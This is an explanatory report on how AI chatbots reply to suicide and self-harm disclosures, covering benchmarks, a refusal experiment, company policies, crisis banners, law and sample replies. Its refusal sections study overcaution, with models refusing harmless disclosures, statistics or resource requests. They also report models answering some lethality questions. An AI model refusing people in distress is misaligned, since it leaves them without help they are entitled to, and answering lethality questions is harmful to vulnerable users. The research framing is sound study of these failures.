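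| A disclaimer about the AI's role | 8.3% of criteria (*DistressBench*) |

All of these scores rate the text of a reply, not its effect on the person, and they don't closely track clinicians' overall opinions. DistressBench's clinicians also recorded whether they would send each reply. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the ones they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send, so a model that gains ten points on a benchmark may or may not be helping more people survive.

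## How refusal, instructions and product rules shape the reply

Training shapes what a model writes after a crisis disclosure, but the company's written instructions, the filters around the model and the law can also change what the person sees. Any of these three can turn a reply into a refusal.

### Why a model might refuse a disclosure

AI companies train models to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm. A disclosure contains many of the same words, but the person is describing distress and may not be asking for anything dangerous. A model or filter that reacts mainly to the words can treat a disclosure as a request for instructions.

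Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which shows how a model can refuse a harmless question and still answer a dangerous one. Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to suggest online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. But ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about lethality. The models tested are now out of date.

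A reply can refuse to give dangerous information and still respond to the rest of the message. If the person who doesn't want to burden their family also asks how to end their life, the reply should withhold that information. It might say, "I can't help with that. It sounds exhausting to carry this alone, and you deserve help with it tonight." No trial has tested this wording.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond cautiously to the rest. Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule in its system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), if someone mentions distress and asks for information they could use to harm themselves, Claude should withhold the information and address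 the distress.

A reply can also appear helpful but fail to respond to the person. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce two replies from early 2026 to people asking about ways to die. Both withheld the information. One declined in a single sentence and gave a web address, while the other acknowledged the person's pain, listed services to call or text, and suggested contacting a friend, relative or doctor.

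### An experiment with labels and instructions

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reply better when they know that a post is about suicide or when they have instructions for answering it. They used 1,504 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek support. They added 1,500 posts from a social media collection on self-harm and 243 posts from X that annotators had labeled as self-harm.

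Eight models answered the posts under four conditions:

- The post alone, with a request for a kind, clear and helpful reply.
- The post with a label describing the risk. For Reddit posts, a classifier supplied themes such as loneliness, feeling like a burden, or possible very high suicide risk. For the other posts, the label was self-harm.
- The post with a protocol for responding, which the researchers developed with clinicians.
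- The post with both the label and the protocol.

An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, then checked each reply for refusal. It counted open refusals, replies that only sent the person elsewhere, and generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. It also looked for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk, giving inaccurate resources or agreeing with a harmful belief. One fault was enough to flag a reply, so a flagged reply wasn't necessarily dangerous.

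When given only the post, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five models refused less than 3% of the time. Flagged replies were far more common than refusals, mostly because models missed or failed to respond to signs of distress. The table shows the percentage of replies to the Reddit posts that were flagged.

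| Model | Post alone | With label | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
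| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Labels made some models refuse less often. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But on those posts, the share of flagged replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and didn't fall significantly for any. Results on the other two sets of posts were mixed. Gemma-3-27B did especially badly on the posts from X, where the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant resources and advice to seek more urgent help than the situation called for.

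This doesn't show that recognizing suicide risk makes a reply worse. The researchers told models to use the labels as context but "not mention the labels explicitly." A model that followed this instruction too cautiously might have avoided mentioning suicide, and the judge would then have flagged its reply for missing the risk.

The protocol worked much better. It significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts) when used alone, and in all 24 when combined with labels. It also reduced refusals in the models that refused most often.

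The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on the posts from X. The share of Gemini's replies that were flagged barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.5%, but fell to 2.1% when the model also had the label. This is probably because, without a label, the model had to judge the level of risk itself and chose the wrong set of instructions. Labels may therefore be most useful for choosing which instructions a model follows.

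Goel and colleagues also examined some of the models' internal workings. They found that the process behind refusals of harmful requests contributes to refusals of disclosures, but suppressing it usually didn't make the replies safer.

The fall in flagged replies probably overstates how much the protocol would help people. The protocol covers much of what the judge checks. It tells models to name their concern and give the correct crisis line, and the judge looks for missed risk and inaccurate resources. For people in crisis, the protocol also calls for short replies without general advice, which give models fewer chances to make mistakes. GPT-5-nano's judgments don't show whether someone would find such a reply cold or act on it.

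Most of the models were also small. Six were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the only recent commercial model, had the fewest flagged Reddit replies before it received any help, so newer and larger models may benefit less from that help.

Anthropic's experience suggests that instructions still matter for stronger models. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the system prompt in its own app largely dealt with these and other safety problems. A company that builds on the same models without equivalent instructions may not get the same improvement.

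### What the clinicians' protocol tells a model to write

The protocol sorts posts into three tiers. Its warning signs include feeling like a burden, feeling alone or unloved, and having less fear of death or pain.

| Tier | When it applies | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Suicidal thoughts, a plan, intent or a past attempt, or all three warning signs | Express concern, validate the distress, give an emergency instruction and 988, urge contact with a trusted person, then ask whether the person is safe and can reach one of these supports |
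| Elevated | Hopelessness, or two warning signs | Validate what they shared, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, mention 988 and emergency care, encourage human support, and perhaps offer a short coping step |
| Standard | Anything else | Give empathy and practical help, without raising suicide unless the post calls for it |

In every tier, the model must not claim that it has contacted anyone, and it must not promise confidentiality or a particular outcome.

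The crisis reply should stay under about 150 words, less than half the typical length in DistressBench. It should give the emergency instruction before ending with a question.

The protocol is less suited to the person who doesn't want to burden their family with this. Their message belongs in the crisis tier, so the model would urge them to contact a trusted person right now. They may take that to mean a family member, so the reply could suggest someone outside the family.

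The crisis tier also rules out coping exercises, whereas DistressBench's clinicians often wanted a step to reduce distress. Under the protocol, the reply is "a brief safety bridge to real human help," so anything that delays contact with a person is a distraction. The counterargument is that some people won't contact anyone, and a coping step may be the only part of the reply they use. Goel and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without a coping step, so their results don't show which approach is better.

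### What the product adds around the model's text

A consumer app may show a crisis line even when the model doesn't mention one. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects them, the app shows a banner with crisis services for the user's location. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a system separate from Claude produces the banner. The banner can also offer a safety plan that takes about five minutes to fill in on Koko's website.

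The banner won't appear again for about two hours, so if someone dismisses it and then discloses something more serious half an hour later, Claude's reply has to include the crisis line number. The reply also has to include it if the classifier misses the disclosure, or if another company's product uses Claude without adding a banner.

ChatGPT also shows a panel with local crisis services. According to an August 2025 OpenAI post, ChatGPT's filters can block a reply that violates the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones that year, so the reply may come from a different model than the one the user chose.

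Meta leaves more of these choices to other companies. It offers a model called Llama Guard that can identify text about suicide and self-harm, but developers who build on Llama decide whether to use it. Two apps built on the same Llama model can therefore handle the same disclosure very differently.

These systems make tests harder to interpret because researchers who send a message directly to a model won't see the banner that an app user would see. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit focused on children and technology, tested Claude's app and website using accounts that represented teenagers. When testers signaled a crisis, Claude showed resources that included a way to call or text 988 from within the product, and it stayed focused on the crisis when they changed the subject.

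A crisis panel appears only if the system detects the danger. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes an independent evaluation by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct high-risk users to 988, but it failed to do so in some cases.

OpenAI also tries to reduce the chance that a model will miss danger because it sees only one message. In May 2026, it said it was using "safety summaries," short notes about serious risks in earlier chats that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In the company's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so it is unclear how many responses were still unsafe. The notes can't help someone whose first message to ChatGPT is the disclosure.

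### When someone else finds out

Some products can now alert another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend, relative or caregiver in advance. The contact must accept the invitation within a week. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it works as follows:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
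2. Trained staff review the situation.
3. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a brief message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no transcript or details from the chat.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts when there are signs of acute distress.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact could help someone who finds it too hard to start a conversation with a friend. It can't replace the emergency instruction, because OpenAI only aims to complete its review in under an hour, and someone who may act on their thoughts could be in danger before then. Most people writing to a chatbot may also never have chosen a contact.

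OpenAI's alert feature could also discourage disclosure, because someone who reads that another person may find out might stop writing or deny being in danger. OpenAI hasn't published data on how often this happens or whether the alerts prevent harm. Telling users about the possible alert is still better than hiding it, because an unexpected message to a friend could make the user less willing to ask for help again.

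The reply also has to match what the product does, so a developer can't use the same sentence about privacy in every product. The clinicians' protocol forbids a model from saying that it will contact anyone, which is correct for a chatbot that can't. In a product with Trusted Contact, it would be false to say that nobody else will find out.

An AI company may not send emergency services to a user in crisis. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did so.

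### What companies say the reply should do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want a disclosure to lead to human help, but they differ on how much else the reply should contain.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help. It named 988 for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and an international directory for other countries. OpenAI says ChatGPT should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

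In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude should respond with care and compassion and point people to helplines, mental health professionals, or trusted friends or family. In an undated protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says it designs Claude to remain supportive while encouraging human contact. Neither document requires Claude to ask about immediate danger or suggest something the person can do in the next few minutes.

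Google's February 2026 policy, as written, is more restrictive because it only redirects people to crisis resources. But a Gemini reply that Saltz and Leibowicz collected that month acknowledged the person's pain and suggested several coping techniques before listing crisis services. The policy therefore doesn't describe every Gemini reply.

Anthropic's September 2026 system prompt is the most detailed of these documents about wording. Several of its rules bear directly on a single-turn reply:

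- Claude should not promise that a crisis line is confidential or that the authorities won't become involved.
- It should not name methods of suicide or self-harm, even when suggesting that someone move dangerous things out of reach.
- If someone has had a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude should acknowledge it without agreeing that all future help will be as bad.
- It should avoid restating painful feelings in a way that makes them stronger.
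- It should write without headings or bullet points in emotional conversations.

The rule about bad experiences is useful when someone says a crisis line "won't help." The reply can acknowledge that the last call went badly and still offer another option, such as texting or a different service.

Anthropic tells Claude to end its answer to a factual question about suicide by offering to help find support, but not to list specific services unless the person asks. This avoids giving a student a crisis number they don't need, but it works less well when there may be no second message. A person who is testing whether it is safe to disclose may read the answer and leave, so they would get a number only if the banner appeared.

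Companies also disagree about what to suggest to someone with an urge to harm themselves. Anthropic tells Claude not to recommend substitutes that use pain or sensory shock, or that imitate self-harm, because Anthropic believes they reinforce the pattern. ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested such substitutes in the replies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected.

Some of these suggestions have a clinical rationale. Dialectical behavior therapy, a well-supported treatment for suicide attempts and self-harm, teaches people to get through an urge by using intense exercise and changes in temperature. But patients learn these skills with a therapist who can see whether they help. A single reply can avoid the dispute by suggesting slow breathing, which the therapy also teaches, or inviting the person to try something safe that has helped them before.

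### What the law may require

New York has a law on AI companions, and California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. People also use general-purpose chatbots for companionship, so a company that makes one first has to work out whether these laws apply to its product.

What a law requires matters as much as its scope. It could require a company to have a protocol, to refer users to a crisis service or to meet a standard for the reply itself. If the duty is only to refer, "I can't discuss this. Call 988" may be enough to comply, though Goel and colleagues' judge would still count that reply as a refusal of the person. Compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the reply acknowledged the disclosure, asked about danger or gave the person something to do if they weren't ready to call.

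A company's policy doesn't show the minimum the law requires. Anthropic's protocol covers detection, referral and evaluation but cites no law, so readers can't tell which parts the company considers mandatory. Partnership on AI warns that requirements in different places may contradict one another or lack supporting evidence. A company that operates internationally might respond by applying the most restrictive rule everywhere, even where the law allows a more supportive reply.

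Lawsuits can also influence replies. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google and an AI startup would settle lawsuits alleging that chatbots had led to teenage suicides. The cost of a settlement may make companies more cautious, but a settlement doesn't establish what a chatbot should have written.

The legal basis for such cases is also unsettled in the United States. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for content their users post, but lawyers disagree about whether it protects a company whose AI wrote the text.

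### Does a referral protect the person or the company?

A company can easily document a referral to a crisis line and use it as a defense if someone later dies. Critics can reasonably suspect that some replies contain little else for this reason. Saltz and Leibowicz quote researchers who call ending the conversation with a referral a "missed opportunity". They argue that abandoning someone in a crisis could itself be harmful.

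The companies' motives aren't clear from the documents. A company that cared only about liability might prefer a fixed refusal with a phone number, because a longer reply gives the model more chances to write something harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models for more than that, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain their policies.

There is a strong case for always showing a panel with a working helpline number, whatever the company's reasons for doing so. Models don't produce the same reply every time, and some of the DistressBench conversations offered no route to human help. A warm reply can also be dangerous if it keeps someone talking to a chatbot when they need urgent care, a concern Common Sense Media raised about teenagers in a November 2025 assessment. The panel gives the person a way to reach human help even if the model's text is poor or a filter has removed it.

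The case against giving only a referral is also strong. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore such messages, and many people have reasons for not calling that a number doesn't address. QPR, a widely used suicide prevention course for the general public, teaches people to question, persuade and refer, so giving only a number skips the first two steps.

Clinicians sometimes go beyond a referral and make a "warm handoff," connecting the patient directly to the next person who will help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A button that opens a text conversation with 988 would remove one step for the user. It still wouldn't be a warm handoff in the clinical sense, because the counselor wouldn't know what the person had told the chatbot, so the person would have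 to explain everything again.

A guaranteed referral does the most harm when it replaces the rest of the reply. A company can avoid this by having the product show a crisis panel while the model responds to what the person wrote. The model should still include a crisis line number in its reply, because the panel may fail to appear or the person may have learned to ignore it.

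## Writing the reply: content, order and length

Even when the product shows a crisis panel, the model must still choose the content, order and length of its reply. The table builds a reply, one or two sentences at a time, to a person who wrote, "I can't stop thinking about ending my life, and I don't want to put this on my family." The chatbot has no information about the person's country or age. This reply and the others below are illustrations that no trial has tested.

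| Part | Wording | Words | Running total | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "It sounds exhausting to keep having thoughts of ending your life while trying to protect your family." | 17 | 17 | Studies of crisis calls, and users' own preferences |
| Care | "You deserve help with this." | 5 | 22 | Indirect, from trials of repeated caring messages |
| Emergency instruction | "If you might act on these thoughts soon, call your local emergency number now." | 14 | 36 | Clinical and official guidance |
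| Means safety | "Either way, move away from anything you might use to hurt yourself." | 12 | 48 | Clinical guidance, untested in a message |
| Crisis line | "In the US, you can call or text 988. Elsewhere, Befrienders Worldwide lists local helplines." | 15 | 63 | Callers' reports, without a comparison group |
| Answer to one fear | "You don't have to tell your family first." | 8 | 71 | Two trials with conflicting results |
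| Trusted person | "You could also tell an adult you trust that you're struggling." | 11 | 82 | An association in one survey |
| Coping step | "If something safe has helped before, even a little, try it now." | 12 | 94 | Part of safety plans, untested alone |
| Question | "Do you think you might act on these thoughts today?" | 10 | 104 | Trials that found no harm from asking |

In order, the sentences form a 104-word reply, which takes about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the product can't take another message, the reply should leave out the question, which shortens it to 94 words.

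The reply includes Befrienders Worldwide because the chatbot doesn't know which country the user is in. Befrienders Worldwide lists emotional support helplines around the world, and Samaritans suggests it for people outside the UK. A chatbot could make the name a link. The phrase "an adult you trust" may sound slightly odd to a 40-year-old, but it steers a 14-year-old away from relying only on a friend of the same age.

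Some survey evidence supports including the sentence about a trusted person. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional (1.09, 0.66 to 1.86). The survey can't establish that the suggestions caused the contact, because people with close friends may be more likely both to get the suggestion and to follow it. The lack of a detectable association for professional support isn't a reason to drop the crisis line, because chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of participants, which left few people for comparison.

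Someone can follow the suggestion "Tell an adult you trust that you're struggling" without disclosing everything. A person who can't imagine saying the word "suicide" to a friend may still manage to send "I'm having a bad night."

### Why the acknowledgement comes first

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The top-ranked reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately. Participants were split over connecting the person to a human straight away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

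Preferences also depended on risk. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked resources and handoffs an average of 1.3 places above replies that engaged with what the person had written. Among those with two or more signs of high risk, the gap was only 0.07 places, so the people most likely to need this reply had the weakest preference for a referral. This is a reason not to open with a phone number, although participants ranked replies to a hypothetical message, and a reply that people prefer isn't necessarily safer.

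Official guidance for people who answer suicidal posts online recommends a similar order. National Suicide Prevention Alliance's *Responding to suicidal content online* (2021), a guide for moderators of adult communities in England and Wales, advises them to listen, empathize, explain what they can and can't do, and then say where to get support. National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Support for Suicidal Individuals on Social and Digital Media* (2022), a toolkit first published in 2018 by the service now called 988, includes five sample replies, all of which open with sympathy before giving a phone number or website. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* still recommends the toolkit. Both guides are based on experience and consultation rather than trials.

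Both guides also make an exception for someone in immediate danger, who needs emergency services first. A chatbot often can't tell whether the person writing is in immediate danger, so the reply limits the acknowledgement and the caring sentence to a total of 22 words. The emergency instruction then begins after about six seconds of reading. A longer opening would feel warmer to some people, but it would delay the emergency instruction, which matters most to someone about to act.

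The illustration leaves out the alliance's step about what the helper can and can't do. If the person asks the chatbot to send someone and the product has no way to contact anyone, "I can't contact anyone for you" is worth including, because the person may otherwise wait for help that isn't coming.

### How long the reply should be

People who have just written about something painful may have less attention for what they read next. Hunter and Shields (2024), in *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory*, randomly assigned 282 people to spend six minutes typing about either an unresolved source of stress or the previous day. Participants then saw colored squares for half a second and said whether one had changed color. Those who had written about stress did worse by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers estimated that the stress group paid attention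 on 87% of trials, compared with 90% for the other group.

Someone who types a crisis disclosure has done something similar. But the effect was small, an earlier study of 171 people found no effect, and the task was remembering squares, which differs from reading advice.

Severe stress may impair working memory more than everyday stress does. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) summarizes a meta-analysis in which acute stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between tasks. Dang disputes how the meta-analysis classified tests of self-control but not its finding on memory. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* (Lukasik, Waris and colleagues, 2019) found no link between everyday stress and working memory in a large sample of American adults without depression. None of these studies tested people in a suicidal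 crisis.

*Psychology of a Crisis* (2014), a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, warns that people under intense stress struggle to keep track of several facts at once, remember less than usual and misread confusing instructions. They may also hold on to the first message they get, even if a more accurate one follows. The guide recommends simple messages that offer an action people can carry out, partly because acting can restore a sense of control and reduce hopelessness. It also recommends repeating a message through several sources, which a single reply can't do. The CDC wrote the guide for disasters, which it distinguishes from personal emergencies.

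*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup. Participants most often suggested practical changes such as shorter replies and fewer questions in each turn.

The official samples are also short. The Lifeline toolkit's five replies run from 28 to 49 words. The alliance's sample for someone who seems to have a plan is about 50 words, and its longest sample is about 100. The typical reply in *DistressBench* was more than three times that length, and longer replies scored higher.

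There are good reasons to write a longer reply. In *DistressBench*, clinicians asked for specific steps because a person might need them. A chatbot's reply also stays on the screen, so the person can skim it or come back to it, unlike a spoken warning. Short replies can also easily become generic. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those said an AI should not respond that way. People who got such replies more often also reported worse outcomes after their conversations. The alliance warns that a badly used template can make someone in crisis feel rejected or ignored.

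The case for short replies rests mostly on evidence of how stress affects attention in other settings. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a chatbot's reply people in a suicidal crisis read, and that measurement is needed to settle the dispute over length. Researchers could fairly easily start with less distressed users and record how far they scroll.

Until then, the order of the sentences can help a lot. If the first 36 words contain the acknowledgement, the caring sentence and the emergency instruction, someone who stops there still has the most urgent part. Short paragraphs help too, because the emergency instruction is easier to find on its own line than in the middle of a block of text. The alliance recommends clear language and short, simple sentences, and that advice applies to replies of any length.

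Even with a good opening, a 700-word reply can make a person feel they have been handed a leaflet, and it gives them many more places to stop reading.

### The same reply in about 50 words

This illustration has 47 words:

> It sounds exhausting to keep having thoughts of ending your life. If you might act on them soon, call your local emergency number now. In the US, you can call or text 988. Elsewhere, Befrienders Worldwide lists local helplines. You don't have to tell your family first.

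The shortened reply keeps the acknowledgement, the emergency instruction, the crisis line and the answer to the fear about family. The answer stays because it is now the only sentence that responds to what this person wrote about their family, and without it the reply would fit almost any disclosure.

This version leaves out the caring sentence, means safety, the trusted person, the coping step and the question. Means safety is the most serious loss because it can protect someone who doesn't intend to call anybody. If the person is known to be in the United States, there is room to restore means safety. "You can call or text 988" takes six words instead of 15, and adding the 12-word means safety sentence brings the total to 50.

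The 104-word reply would earn 93% on the six-item rubric invented earlier to show how *DistressBench* scores replies, and the 47-word reply would earn 80%. The shorter reply scores lower because it omits the step to ease distress, which is one criterion. Real rubrics have more criteria, so the shorter reply would probably miss more of them.

The 104-word version seems the better default, since it offers something to people who won't call a crisis line and still takes less than half a minute to read. The short version suits someone who appears close to acting, because that person needs one instruction more than several options. The alliance's samples also use fewer words for the person who has a plan.

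### When the person has already harmed themselves

Here the emergency instruction moves to the front and loses its "if." The alliance classes someone who has taken action to end their life as needing urgent crisis support and medical attention. An illustration:

> Please call your local emergency number now, even if you feel all right. If someone safe is nearby, ask them to stay with you. You deserve care, whatever led to this.

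The reply includes "even if you feel all right" because someone in distress may misjudge how badly they are hurt. In the alliance's sample, the moderator tells the person to go to a hospital or call 999 "if you need medical attention," which leaves that judgment to the injured person. The reply doesn't ask what the person did, since emergency staff can find that out and the question would delay the call. It lists a crisis line second because a counselor can't treat an injury.

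The alliance's moderators also offer to phone an ambulance if the person sends their name and address. Most chatbots can't do that, so a model that has learned from such samples must not copy the offer.

If someone writes that they hurt themselves last month without wanting to die, telling them to call an ambulance would seem to ignore what they wrote. The reply can acknowledge what happened, tell them to get medical help if an injury still needs it, and ask whether they are thinking about suicide now. If it is unclear when they hurt themselves, the reply should still begin with the medical instruction, worded with an "if."

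### When a practical request hints at despair

The Lifeline toolkit gives the example of a parent who can't afford treatment for a daughter with fibromyalgia and doesn't know how to keep going. *Social Media Safety Toolkit for Veterans, Their Families, and Friends* includes a post that is mostly about college fees and a bad credit score. A chatbot could answer either with budgeting advice and miss the distress.

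Suppose someone asks for a letter to their landlord and adds, "Not that it'll matter after this month." The reply might open like this illustration:

> You wrote that this won't matter after this month. Are you thinking about suicide? If you are, you can call or text 988 in the US. If you might act soon, call your local emergency number. Here's the letter to your landlord.

The question matters more here than in the main example because the person hasn't said they are suicidal. Samaritans encourages people to ask directly, and says this can make the other person feel less alone. Quoting the worrying phrase shows why the chatbot is asking, so the question seems less like an accusation.

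The question should come before the letter, because a person who came for a letter may copy it and leave. A tenant who was only being sarcastic loses a few seconds reading the question. The reply should still include the letter, because a desperate tenant may need the housing problem solved as well.

A request can be a warning sign. The alliance lists drawing up a will and giving things away as arrangements that may indicate suicidal feelings. Many people write wills for ordinary reasons, but if the person also expresses despair in the same message, the chatbot should address their safety before drafting anything.

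### When the user appears to be a child

A mention of homework or a teacher may be the only clue to a user's age. Asking how old they are would use up the reply's one question, so the chatbot should write for a child whenever the clues point that way. The emergency instruction stays. The suggestion about a trusted adult moves up and becomes more direct:

> Please tell an adult you trust today, such as a relative, a teacher or a school nurse. You can say, "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I need help."

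This illustration gives the child words to use because starting the conversation may be the hardest part. Listing a relative, a teacher and a school nurse gives the child other people to tell if a parent is part of the problem. Samaritans similarly advises encouraging under-18s to contact a trusted adult or family member. It suggests Childline, a UK service for people up to the age of 19, for young people who don't want to talk to anyone they know. If the user's country is known, the chatbot should name the equivalent service there.

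A child can call a crisis line without telling family first, but might read "You don't have to tell your family first" as advice to keep the secret. The meaning is clearer if the reply says "your parents" instead of "your family" and immediately afterward suggests telling another adult.

### When hotlines have already failed the person

Repeating the number as if the person had never heard of it would be the worst answer. The alliance advises moderators to acknowledge someone's reasons for avoiding a service and then explore whether they might try again. In one of its samples, a moderator notes that the person's doctor wasn't helpful and suggests asking for a different one. A chatbot could write:

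> It makes sense to hesitate after a call that didn't help. Another counselor might handle it differently, and some lines let you text instead. If you don't want to try again, a friend or a doctor could help you get through today.

This illustration doesn't defend the hotline or promise that the next call will go better. It would still need the emergency instruction, which applies even to someone who never wants to speak to a counselor again. The hotline number can come last, in case they change their mind.

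The word "failed" can mean that the counselor was cold, the wait was too long, or the police came. Some people fear the consequences of a disclosure more than the conversation itself. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues worried that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were hospitalized themselves. If the person gives a reason like that, the reply should address it instead of guessing at another.

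### When the danger is violence at home

The World Health Organization teaches health workers a five-step response called LIVES, which stands for Listen, Inquire, Validate, Enhance safety and Support (*Caring for women subjected to violence*). According to Safer Families, validating includes assuring people that they are not to blame, and enhancing safety means discussing with them a plan to protect themselves if the violence happens again.

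A single reply can do parts of this. It can show that it has understood, say that the violence isn't the person's fault, and point to a service. It can't ask about needs such as childcare and then act on the answer, or work out a safety plan. LIVES also assumes a health worker talking to a patient, whereas a chatbot's words appear on a screen that the violent person may check. An illustration that takes this into account:

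> If you're in danger now, get somewhere safer if you can and call your local emergency number. The violence isn't your fault. If someone might check this device, use a different one to find a domestic violence helpline.

Several parts of the main reply become risky in this situation. "Tell your family" could mean telling the person who is violent. Texting a crisis line leaves messages on the phone, and a reply from the counselor may light up the screen. A long answer takes longer to read and is harder to hide. The reply also shouldn't urge the user to leave the relationship or confront anyone, because it can't help them plan how to do that safely.

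If the person is also suicidal, the reply should keep the emergency instruction for both dangers and mention a crisis line they can call from another phone. PAHO's *Health care for women subjected to intimate partner violence or sexual violence* lists immediate emotional needs alongside physical needs and ongoing safety, so the reply should address both the suicide risk and the violence.

### What to leave out

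Some sentences can do harm or take up space better used for others. A few appear in official samples that suited a human moderator but don't suit a chatbot.

- Details of methods, even in advice to put something away. The alliance tells moderators to remove posts that mention methods because they can give vulnerable people information and increase the risk.
- Promises of confidentiality. Three of the Lifeline toolkit's five samples call the phone line confidential, but a counselor may send help without the caller's agreement. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants rated openness about the limits of privacy as more important than warmth. Those whose chatbots had promised confidentiality also tended to rely on them more, though the promise may not be the cause.
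- Promises of rescue or recovery, such as "Help is on the way" or "You'll feel better tomorrow." CDC's rule is never to promise anything outside one's control. If help doesn't come or tomorrow is no better, the person has a reason to distrust the next reply.
- Guilt. The alliance's list of things not to say includes asking about the person's children, family or partner. For someone who already believes they are a burden, "Think what this would do to your family" adds another way in which they are hurting people.
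- A diagnosis. One message isn't enough to tell depression from grief, exhaustion or the effects of a medicine. Even a correct label wouldn't tell the person what to do tonight.
- Claims of shared experience or feeling, such as "I've been there." They are false when software makes them, and participants in the same survey ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations first among seven qualities. *DistressBench* also asks for empathy without "excessive anthropomorphism." Samaritans suggests that a friend write, "I care about you," which is true of a friend but not of software.
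- Long lists of numbers. The alliance recommends offering a mix of phone, online and face-to-face help, which is reasonable because some people can't or won't call. Two ways to reach the same service give them a choice without making them search a list.
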